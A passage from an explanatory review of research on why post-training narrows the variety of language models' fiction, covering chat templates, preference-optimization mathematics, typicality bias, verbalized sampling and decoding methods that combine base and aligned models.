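where aₙ is the surprise of the last answer after the model has read the others, in bits per byte of text, and h̄ is the average surprise of the answers when the model reads each one alone. Random characters would have a high aₙ because they never become predictable, so C lowers the score of implausible text.

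Suppose ten baker stories have an average surprise of 1 bit per byte when each is read alone, so C is 0.5. If reading nine of them first lowers the surprise of the tenth to 0.4, the score is 0.2. If the surprise falls only to 0.9, the score is 0.45, because the first nine helped much less in predicting the tenth.

Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten answers from each checkpoint to each of 300 general prompts, using a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff. The score fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR, which supports the view that both SFT and DPO narrow the output. The result is less informative about fiction, because the answers were at most 100 tokens long and most of the prompts didn't ask for stories.

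The measure also needs more testing. It correctly classified up to 85% of the sets of answers that people had written to be either varied or similar, compared with 90% for the best embedding method. On artificial examples, one scoring model scored several kinds of scrambled text higher than several kinds of coherent text, the opposite of what the researchers intended.

### The chat template as a separate cause

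SFT normally introduces the chat template, so the drop between the base model and the SFT checkpoint can reflect both what the model learned from the answers and what it learned to do when the template's markers appear. The earlier comparison by Yun and colleagues shows that the markers affect the writing even when the weights stay the same.

For example, they asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The headlines covered subjects such as sport, health and politics without the template, but were overwhelmingly about science with it.

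Asking for more variety while keeping the template hardly made stories more varied. For one Llama model, the distance between stories on the Reddit prompts was 0.33 with the ordinary template and 0.34 when the prompt also encouraged creativity. Removing the template raised it to 0.48. A higher temperature increased variety with and without the template, but less with it.

Yun and colleagues then varied the format during training by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model several times on the same instructions and answers. The table gives the average embedding distance on the Reddit prompts and on a set of very short everyday stories.

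| Training and use | Reddit prompts | Everyday stories |
|---|---|---|
| Template in training and in use | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Template in training, none in use | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| No template in training or in use | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Template in use, with plain text as a third of the training data | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that training without a template preserves variety about as well as removing it afterwards. That was true for the Reddit prompts, but on the everyday stories, training without the template gained only about a third as much variety. This is probably because a model trained on plain requests learns to respond to them in the way it was trained to write. If the model was trained with template markers, leaving them out makes the prompt look less like its training examples and more like ordinary text. Adding plain documents to the training data barely helped in either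 test.

When each model wrote 32 answers to general questions and a reward model picked the best, the version trained without a template did better than the version trained with one. Removing the template only after training made the answers worse. Training without a template therefore looks more promising for a developer who wants both variety and reliable answers, though the quality test didn't include fiction.

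Yun and colleagues give no diversity score for the original base model, so we can't tell exactly how much of the loss at SFT is due to the template. On the Reddit prompts, removing the template from their five aligned models raised the embedding distance by 0.09 to 0.12. Karouzos and colleagues found a drop of 0.30 between the base model and Think's SFT checkpoint. If the template had a similar effect there, it would account for about a third of the drop. This estimate is rough because the studies used different embedding models and prompts.

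### Does safety training narrow fiction?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful or offensive content. It could plausibly also narrow fiction, by making villains milder or ending more quarrels in apologies. Developers usually mix safety examples with the rest of their SFT and preference data, so even comparing checkpoints from every stage doesn't isolate the effect of those examples.

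*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) seems the most relevant study because its subtitle refers to the price of "debiasing" language models. It compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the finished chat version, which differs by all of post-training, including training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Mohammadi attributes the differences to RLHF, but the comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT, or the effects of safety examples from those of other examples.

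The experiments do add evidence of narrowing in general. In one, each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers varied less in name, background and opinion. In another, both models wrote about Grace Hopper, a pioneer of computer programming, by continuing the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's continuations fell into a few distinct groups. When Mohammadi deliberately pushed one continuation off its usual course, the model returned to a familiar version.

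The Hopper test used the same plain opening for both models, so the chat template can't explain the result. But the test was about a real person, and some of the base model's extra variety may have come from false claims. Making up different details each time is a fault in an encyclopedia, though it could be what a writer wants in stories about an invented baker.

Mohammadi also gave both models the opening "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" and measured the entropy of each next token. The calculation included only the five most likely tokens, which underestimates entropy when the probability is spread widely. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the entropy is about 10 bits, but the top five contribute only 0.05. This should mostly lower the base model's measured entropy, but the base model still had the higher average.

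Safety training is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing. In West and Potts's tests, aligned Llama models chose 7 as a random number and started every sleep poem with "Softly", and neither habit makes the output safer. Safety examples might still have a large effect on horror, crime or war stories, which those tests didn't cover.

Neither Mohammadi nor any of the OLMo studies varied safety training alone, so they don't show its effect on fiction. OLMo's published data would allow a fair test. A researcher could train two copies of the same base model, one with the safety examples and one with an equal number of harmless requests, then give both the same prompts and chat template. Half the prompts could be about ordinary subjects such as the baker's oven, and half about murder, cruelty or revenge. If the copies differed only on the darker prompts, that would mean safety training narrows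 what the model is willing to write about, whereas a difference on both kinds would mean it changes how the model writes in general.

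## The lighthouse keeper stories and how preference training concentrates probability

The OLMo checkpoints show when a model's stories become alike, but not why finished models favor those particular stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of one such story in the training data. About half of the stories they collected from four aligned models contained a lighthouse, although lighthouses are rare in novels, on the web and in post-training examples. The mathematics of preference optimization shows how training can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern. It also suggests that the model retains much of the missing variety.

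### Elias, Mara and Elara

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Each model received five very similar requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each, and together they produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to save money, and report that larger ones from the same families behave the same way.

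The researchers used another model to pick out the names, settings and professions in each story, then found the smallest group of words that covered most of the collection. There are 11: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, compared with 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

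| Uses per million words | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| baker | 0 | 36 | 299 | 66 | 20 |

All four models often write about lighthouses, but they give their characters very different names. Gemini, GPT and Olmo each have a different most common name, and Claude rarely uses any of the three. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also treats recurring names as part of a model's fingerprint, with Elara typical of Google's Gemma. Hamilton and Mimno think that all current models were probably trained on some of the same preference data. That could explain the lighthouses, but shared data would more likely have led the models to use the same name most often.

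An open request like "Write a story" may produce the worst repetition. Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts had similar results, but they give no figures. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a much more detailed prompt, the first part of Franz Kafka's "Give It Up", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery appears as a landmark in 16 of the 100.

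Most readers would also expect a policeman to give directions, so that part of the repetition is unsurprising. But nothing in Kafka's opening favours the second left over the third right, yet GPT-4 made the same choice half the time.

### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data to check whether the model was simply copying what it had read. In the fiction they found in its pretraining data, "Elara" occurs about once per million words. The core words are more common in the stories used for post-training, but still not very common:

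| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

About 3.9% of the 78,958 stories contain a core word. Many of the others are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some have crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples had a disproportionate influence.

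That conclusion may be too strong, because the 3.9% covers every kind of request. About three quarters of the stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and someone who wants fan fiction usually names the characters. Suppose only 2,500 of the stories answered an open request such as "Write a story", and 2,000 of those had a core word. A model that copied its examples faithfully would then use a core word in 80% of its answers to open requests, even though those 2,000 stories made up less than 3% of the total. Counting core words only in answers to open requests would settle this, but Hamilton and Mimno don't report that figure.

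The DPO figure has a different problem, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers and not the rejected ones. If 8% of the preferred stories have a core word, training should make those words more likely if 4% of the rejected stories have one, but less likely if 12% do.

Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They didn't test this and leave it as a question for future work. Avoidance alone probably wouldn't explain the increase. If it removed four fifths of the stories but none with a core word, the share with a core word would rise from 3.9% to just under 20%, far below 88.3%.

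The most important gap is the lack of samples from a base model. The Olmo 3 base model might already write about lighthouses often when a document calls for a short story by an unknown author, in which case post-training strengthened an existing tendency. If it almost never does, post-training created the tendency. A few thousand stories from the base model, prompted with a title page or another suitable frame, would show which is closer to the truth.

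### How a slight preference grows

Besides rewarding preferred answers, RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, usually the SFT checkpoint. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing a particular story y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

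The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. β controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. The new probabilities have to add up to one, which adds a constant λ, and at the maximum the derivative for every story is zero:

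$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every story. Therefore

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO relies on the same formula.

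The exponential amplifies small preferences. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward is the logarithm of a text's strength. If raters prefer lighthouse stories to other stories 60% of the time, a lighthouse story has 1.5 times the strength of another story. Training then multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by 1.5 to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

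The next table starts with a model that writes lighthouse stories 3.9% of the time, and assumes that raters favour all of them equally.

| β | Share after training, if raters prefer them 55% of the time | If raters prefer them 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, if raters preferred lighthouse stories about 63% of the time, the share of these stories would rise from 3.9% to 88.3%. This doesn't show that raters have such a preference, and 3.9% is the share in the training data, not in the model's output before preference training. But a mild preference can be enough to make rare lighthouse stories very common. A slight difference between two companies' raters could also make Elias the most common name in one model and Mara in another.

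If two stories earn the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio between their original probabilities. A plot that the starting model used a hundred times as often as another stays a hundred times as likely, however good the rarer one is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards and a weak penalty tend to produce a target with most of its probability on a narrow set of outputs, so a model that matched its target perfectly would still lack variety.

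Real training may concentrate probability more than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and the penalty only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network can easily learn to produce a single acceptable answer but may be unable to represent the ideal spread of answers. It predicts that the model can then collapse onto fewer and fewer answers if the penalty is weak. That analysis concerns pass-or-fail rewards, so it applies to fiction only by analogy.

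### A taste for typical text

Raters might not care about lighthouses at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general cause, which they call typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives the text, and split the reward into two parts:

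$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Here u(y) is the text's real merit and α is the strength of the bias, with the base model as the starting point. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,u(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all stories of equal merit, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Among these stories, each one's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to a power above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely stories to likely ones. When α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3.

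Suppose a model chooses among four equally good settings for a story, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising these to the power of 3 gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives the new probabilities: 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

| Setting | Starting model | Power 2 | Power 3 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 40% | 53% | 64% | 95% |
| Village | 30% | 30% | 27% | 5% |
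| Bakery | 20% | 13% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Night bus | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Effective number of settings | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

When the story probabilities are raised to the power of 3 and rescaled to sum to 1, night bus stories fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, even though no rater objected to them.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the bias is very unlikely to be due to chance. In four other preference collections, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs.

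These estimates can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story with β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 per token gives a power of only about 1.01, which would barely change the probabilities of the four settings in the table. But whole texts differ so much in probability that even a power of 1.01 matters. In the HelpSteer data, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 times the odds of being preferred. With β at 0.1, training would raise that ratio to the tenth power, making it about 33. The estimate therefore supports a strong shift towards typical texts in general, but it doesn't justify any particular power for a single choice such as the setting.

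Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful than a clumsy one, so raters may have been partly rewarding clarity. The test also wasn't specifically about fiction, although West and Potts's raters similarly preferred pleasant poems to original ones.

Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the bias. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four other collections. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judge models seem to favour their own writing because they favour any text they find easy to predict. Its own main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge, which is slightly reassuring.

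Typicality bias explains the lighthouse stories only if lighthouses were already typical before preference training. Raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely choice more likely and the others less likely, so if the base model rarely wrote about lighthouses, the bias should have made them rarer still. Low word counts in web text don't rule this explanation out, because a word can be rare on the web and common in short stories by unnamed authors. SFT could also have made lighthouses a likely choice before preference training began. The missing base-model sample would help test these explanations too.

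### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the stories

Temperature raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 3 would cancel training that had raised them to a power of 3 if a story were a single choice, as in the table of settings. It doesn't do so for a story made of many tokens, because temperature acts on each token separately. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, while a power applied to whole texts rescales them only once.

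Suppose the starting model can write one lighthouse story, with a probability of 40%, and six village stories, with a probability of 10% each, so it writes about a village 60% of the time. Cubing each story's probability gives 0.064 for the lighthouse story and 0.001 for each village story, or 0.006 for all six.

| | Lighthouse | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 60% |
| After training (power 3 on whole stories) | 91% | 9% |
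| After training, at temperature 3 | 69% | 31% |
| After training, at temperature 10 | 56% | 44% |

The village was the more common setting at first, but six stories shared its probability, and cubing shrank each share separately. Raising the temperature can't put the village back ahead, because temperature never changes the order of the options. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general rule that raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power favours words that lead to a few very likely continuations, while a low temperature favours words that lead to many less likely ones.

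A temperature of 3 would ruin the prose anyway. Suppose that mid-sentence the right token has a 99% probability, and 1,000 wrong ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 3, the right token's probability falls to about 4%. The story's setting is only one choice among hundreds of tokens, but raising the temperature to change it makes all of them more random.

### Asking for five stories and their probabilities

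Zhang and colleagues try to recover the variety with a prompt instead. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks an aligned model for several responses at once, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can also request only responses with a probability below 0.10, and lower limits gave more varied results. The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, so they are its own estimates, not the probabilities the sampling program uses.

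In one published example, Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests all produced stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. In another example, five ordinary requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one about a fork in the road, while verbalized sampling produced five different jokes, all puns.

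On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised average embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose quality could suffer from the more complicated instructions. The judge of quality was another aligned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People recruited through Prolific rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

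| | Ordinary request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list brought nearly all of the improvement in jokes, but stories improved little without a probability beside each one. It isn't obvious why the probabilities help.

Zhang and colleagues explain it with a proof. If a model always gives its most likely answer, they argue, an ordinary request returns the most typical story, a request for a list returns typical items with equal weight, and a request for a distribution can return the base model's own distribution. The last step shows only that a suitable list of stories and probabilities could exist, not that a model will write one. Their best evidence that models sometimes do concerns the names of US states. When Claude 4 Sonnet estimated a probability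 for each state, its average estimates came close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, but nobody has a similar list of frequencies for plots.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over asking for every answer in one list. On simple questions with many correct answers, up to 100 responses from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Those questions had short answers, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings of stories, but it suggests that much of the benefit of verbalized sampling can come from asking for a list.

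When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The aligned models West and Potts tested did this when they produced ten "random" numbers with hardly any repeats. Five stories in one list can therefore differ even if every new request would produce the same first story.

### Deleted or only made unlikely?

In theory, any story the starting model could write keeps some probability after preference training with a KL penalty, because the exponential in the formula is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for the general case. But this guarantee may have little practical use. At a power of 10, the night bus appears about once in a million stories, and no writer will read that many. Actual training could also damage the network's ability to write certain stories well, which the formula doesn't cover.

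Zhang and colleagues' test of Tulu 3, an aligned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is more informative. The base model's poems had an average embedding distance of 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the distance fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so the DPO checkpoint kept 23.8% of the base model's variety. With verbalized sampling, the distance was about 30% after each stage, and the DPO checkpoint kept 66.8% of the variety. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the variety lost with ordinary requests.

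The figure with verbalized sampling was about the same before and after DPO, so preference optimization seems mainly to have changed what the model writes by default. With that prompt, the model could still produce a similar range of poems after DPO. Yun and colleagues' finding that stories become more varied without the chat template is consistent with this, because leaving out the template, like changing the prompt, doesn't change the weights.

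Verbalized sampling still fell 15 points short of the base model. Some of the missing variety may be gone, some may be out of reach of this prompt, and some may have been loops and drift not worth recovering. Embedding distance can't distinguish these possibilities. Recovering two thirds of the distance also doesn't mean recovering two thirds of the base model's poems, since an aligned model could reach the same distance with five very different poems that the base model would never have written.

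Voice may also be harder to recover than plot. The story about the last star has an unusual premise, but its universe "hummed with the silent symphony of distant suns", a phrase that would fit in many chatbot stories. Zhang and colleagues asked people to compare stories by plot, and their main automatic measure mostly captures content, so neither would show that five stories with different plots had the same voice.

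A writer can avoid the lighthouse by asking for a story about a night bus, which the aligned model can still write. But specifying the setting leaves the model hundreds of smaller choices, and its habits can return in any of them. In the Kafka experiment, GPT-4 was given a town, a policeman and a man in a hurry, and it still sent the man down the second left in half of its stories.

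## Combining a base model and its aligned version in one text

Verbalized sampling is meant to recover variety from an aligned model alone. Other methods run the base model alongside the aligned one, so that both influence the same text. Researchers can control how much each model contributes, so these methods are useful for testing what each one adds to a story.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first measured the two models separately in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. The base and aligned versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 each gave ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A classifier grouped equivalent answers, and a reward model scored each answer's quality. On average, the base model gave 8.13 distinct answers with a reward of 1.28, and the aligned model gave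 2.58 with a reward of 7.62.

Not all of the base model's variety was useful. When asked to "name one reputed job", the aligned model answered "data scientist" seven times and "pilot" three times. One of the base model's answers was about an actress choosing a boy for her film, and another turned into an English exam. With BACo, the researchers' method for combining the models, the answers included a doctor, a policeman and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant.

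### Taking turns at each word

BACo switches between the models as it writes. At the end of every word, a program called a router decides which model writes the next one. The best version applies two rules in order:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes.
2. Otherwise, the base model writes if its own most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, and the aligned model writes if not.

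In another version, the aligned model writes the function words, such as "and" or "if", rather than the punctuation. In every version, the aligned model writes the first token, and the text can end only where the aligned model's most likely choice is to stop.

In this example, the request is for a story about a baker, γ is 0.5 and the probabilities are made up:

| Word written | Base model's most likely token | Aligned model's most likely token | Writer |
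|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | The | Aligned (first token) |
| baker | baker, 0.62 | baker | Aligned |
| opened | had, 0.12 | wiped | Base |
| the | the, 0.71 | the | Aligned |
| letter | oven, 0.40 | oven | Base |
| , | comma, 0.45 | comma | Aligned (punctuation) |
| swearing | and, 0.30 | his | Base |
| . | full stop, 0.55 | full stop | Aligned (punctuation) |

The base model wrote only three words, but they determine what happens and how the baker feels. Although both models ranked "oven" first for the fifth word, the base model gave it only a 40% chance. The base model therefore supplied that word, and it happened to sample "letter".

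An appendix to the BACo paper words the combined rule differently. Read literally, that version would have the base model write almost every word regardless of γ, so anyone reproducing BACo should check the published code.

Wang and colleagues also requested five sentences about a girl and her dog, and printed the story generated at each of six thresholds. They used only the second rule and always took the most likely token.

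| γ | Girl and dog | What happens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base only) | Mary and Spot | They play with a ball in the park | 46 |
| 0.9 | Mary and Spot | They go to the park | 45 |
| 0.6 | Mary and Spot | Mary sees a boy playing with a ball | 59 |
| 0.3 | Lily and Max | Lily joins a man's ball game in the park | 85 |
| 0.1 | Sarah and Max | They sit on a porch at sunset | 150 |
| 0 (aligned only) | Lily and Max | They find a clearing full of wildflowers | 146 |

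At a threshold of 0.3, the story has the aligned model's names and the base model's ball game. At 0.1, the base model writes only where it is very uncertain, but the girl's name and the setting still change. Max is a golden retriever in the last three versions. The base-only story is the dullest. With only one story per threshold, the example doesn't show how much stories at the same threshold would vary.

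### Where the 21.3% comes from

The main result is a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality, which depends on a measure called Coverage. Coverage is the area under a curve on a graph of diversity against quality. Changing γ produces the curve for BACo, and changing the temperature produces it for a single model. Both axes run from 0 to 1. On the quality axis, 0 is the base model's score at a temperature of 1, and 1 is the aligned model's score at the same temperature.

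Suppose a method has a diversity of 0.8 at the bottom of the quality range, 0.6 halfway up and 0 at the top. Its Coverage is

$$0.5\times\frac{0.8+0.6}{2}+0.5\times\frac{0.6+0}{2}=0.50$$

Wang and colleagues repeated this for every pairing of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures. Averaged over three collections of prompts, Coverage was 0.403 for BACo and 0.186 for the aligned model, a difference of 0.217, which is close to the reported 21.3%. They also report a rise from 0.165 to 0.463 on WildChat as 29.8%, so their percentages appear to be differences in area, expressed in percentage points. The 21.3% figure doesn't mean that a typical text is a fifth better.

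Most of the gain came from mixing a base model with an aligned one, rather than from the rule for choosing between them. A router that chose at random achieved 19.0%, though it did worse on measures of meaning than on measures of wording. The base model was essential, since mixing two aligned models hardly worked. On NoveltyBench, a set of short requests with many good answers, two aligned models had a Coverage of 0.014, compared with 0.474 for BACo.

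The advantage was much smaller for stories. In that test, the models continued film synopses from the first turning point to the end.

| Story continuations | Base | Aligned | Nudging | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all measures | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| Coverage, meaning only | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.174 |
| Dominance, all measures | 27.2% | 44.4% | 8.1% | 20.3% |

Nudging is an earlier method in which an aligned model adds some tokens to a base model's text. Dominance is the share of the best trade-offs that a method provides. BACo offered a better range of settings than the aligned model, but the aligned model with an adjusted temperature provided more of the best individual results. The researchers note that very high temperatures produce long, poor texts that inflate measures of wording, so some of those results may be artefacts. On measures of meaning, though,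 the aligned model still had a dominance of 41.2%, compared with 24.2% for BACo.

Wang and colleagues argue that such measures miss the structure of long stories, so they also compared where five turning points fell and averaged the differences in position. If the council takes the baker's oven 40% of the way through one story and 60% of the way through another, the difference for that turning point is 0.2. They also compared how emotional intensity rose and fell. BACo's stories varied more than the aligned model's on both measures at similar quality. This is better evidence about plot, but they measured quality by how predictable the text was to the aligned model, which is a weak indicator of how good a story is.

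### What people judged

People did not judge the long stories, because comparing groups of them took too much reading. Four computer science students instead compared answers to 20 NoveltyBench requests and 20 WildChat requests, with three answers from each system. NoveltyBench includes requests for short poems and stories, so the comparison is somewhat relevant to creative writing.

The students judged BACo's answers more diverse than the aligned model's in 79.0% of NoveltyBench comparisons and 63.9% of WildChat ones. They chose one of BACo's answers as the most creative in 79.6% and 61.8% of comparisons, respectively. They also rated the quality of BACo's answers higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench and 3.83 against 3.44 on WildChat.

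These figures overstate BACo's advantage because of the settings. Wang and colleagues matched the two systems on automatic quality scores, which in their published example meant running the aligned model at a temperature of 1.45. The task was to write an email from a woman in Corfu inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit. Two of the aligned model's three emails ended in gibberish, including "GIT Coach volumes BY Windows". Wang and colleagues also told the students that if gibberish in one group of texts made the comparison difficult, they should choose the other group as more diverse.

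The votes are therefore good evidence that BACo is a better way to get variety than raising an aligned model's temperature. They don't show whether people would prefer BACo to an aligned model at normal settings. The votes also cast doubt on the automatic quality scores, which were almost the same for both systems. If the reward model also scored gibberish too highly in the Coverage tests, those results may understate BACo's advantage over the aligned model.

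### Blending the probabilities

In conformative decoding, Peeperkorn and colleagues use both models for every token after the prompt. The aligned model first makes a shortlist with top-p sampling, and the base model then adjusts the odds within it. For each token x on the shortlist, the new probability q is

$$q(x)\propto p_{\text{aligned}}(x)^{\gamma}\;p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ is the weight given to the aligned model, not BACo's threshold. The experiment uses 0.5, which weights the two models equally. According to the text accompanying the formula, a higher γ adds diversity, but because it gives the aligned model more weight in the formula, it should normally reduce diversity.

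Suppose that after "The baker opened the", the aligned model gives "oven" a probability of 0.70, "door" 0.20, "shop" 0.06, "letter" 0.03 and "grave" 0.01. The base model keeps its probabilities from the original baker example. The last column shows a base-model turn in BACo, with the top-p of 0.9 used in BACo's experiments.

| Next word | Aligned, top-p 0.95 | Conformative decoding | Base model's turn in BACo |
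|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| door | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| shop | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| letter | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Conformative decoding makes "shop" almost twice as likely but can never produce "letter", because the aligned model left it off the shortlist.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method with the same Reddit prompts and human-written openings as in their other experiments. Stories for the same prompt became more varied in four of the five model families. In the fifth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the wording became less varied. Across all prompts, the stories from every family covered more of the human stories, and precision held steady or rose slightly.

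The reported improvements are significant but modest. Early trials that blended the models before making the shortlist increased diversity more, but often produced poor text. This suggests that much of the missing variety lies in words the aligned model considers very unlikely, but that many other words it considers very unlikely would make the text worse. No human readers judged the stories, so the claim that quality held up rests on automatic measures.

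### Teaching one model to do both

Because it runs two models, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer in one test, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model, and needed about twice the memory. *CreativeInstruct* avoids this overhead by training a single model on texts that BACo wrote.

The researchers used BACo to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing requests. They put markers before and after each stretch of text by the base model, then fine-tuned the aligned model on the 12,000 marked answers. The aligned model thus learns to write the markers itself, including where a passage in the base model's style should begin and end. As a control, they trained another copy on the same answers without the markers.

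They tested the models on the same kind of film-synopsis stories as Wang and colleagues. To compare plots, GPT-5 mini represented each story as a network of characters, places and events, then estimated how many changes would turn one network into another. Rewording "He saw the body" as "He noticed the corpse" counts as no change, while moving an event to a different point in the story does count. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

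| | Aligned | BACo | Trained without markers | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.309 | 0.255 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
| Vendi score | 2.91 | 3.50 | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| Plot difference | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Distinct names, as a share of all names | 18.1% | 17.9% | 26.6% | 37.1% |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.31 | 3.43 | 3.55 |
| Relevance, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.41 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
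| Writing quality, out of 10 | 5.93 | 5.73 | 5.85 | 6.65 |

*CreativeInstruct* claims a 63% gain in structural diversity over the aligned model. The Vendi score rose by 63%, but the plot scores in the table rose by 49%.

The markers had little effect on embedding distance or plot, since training without them produced about 90% of the gain on both. They helped more with names and writing quality. In the other four models, training without markers also damaged coherence more.

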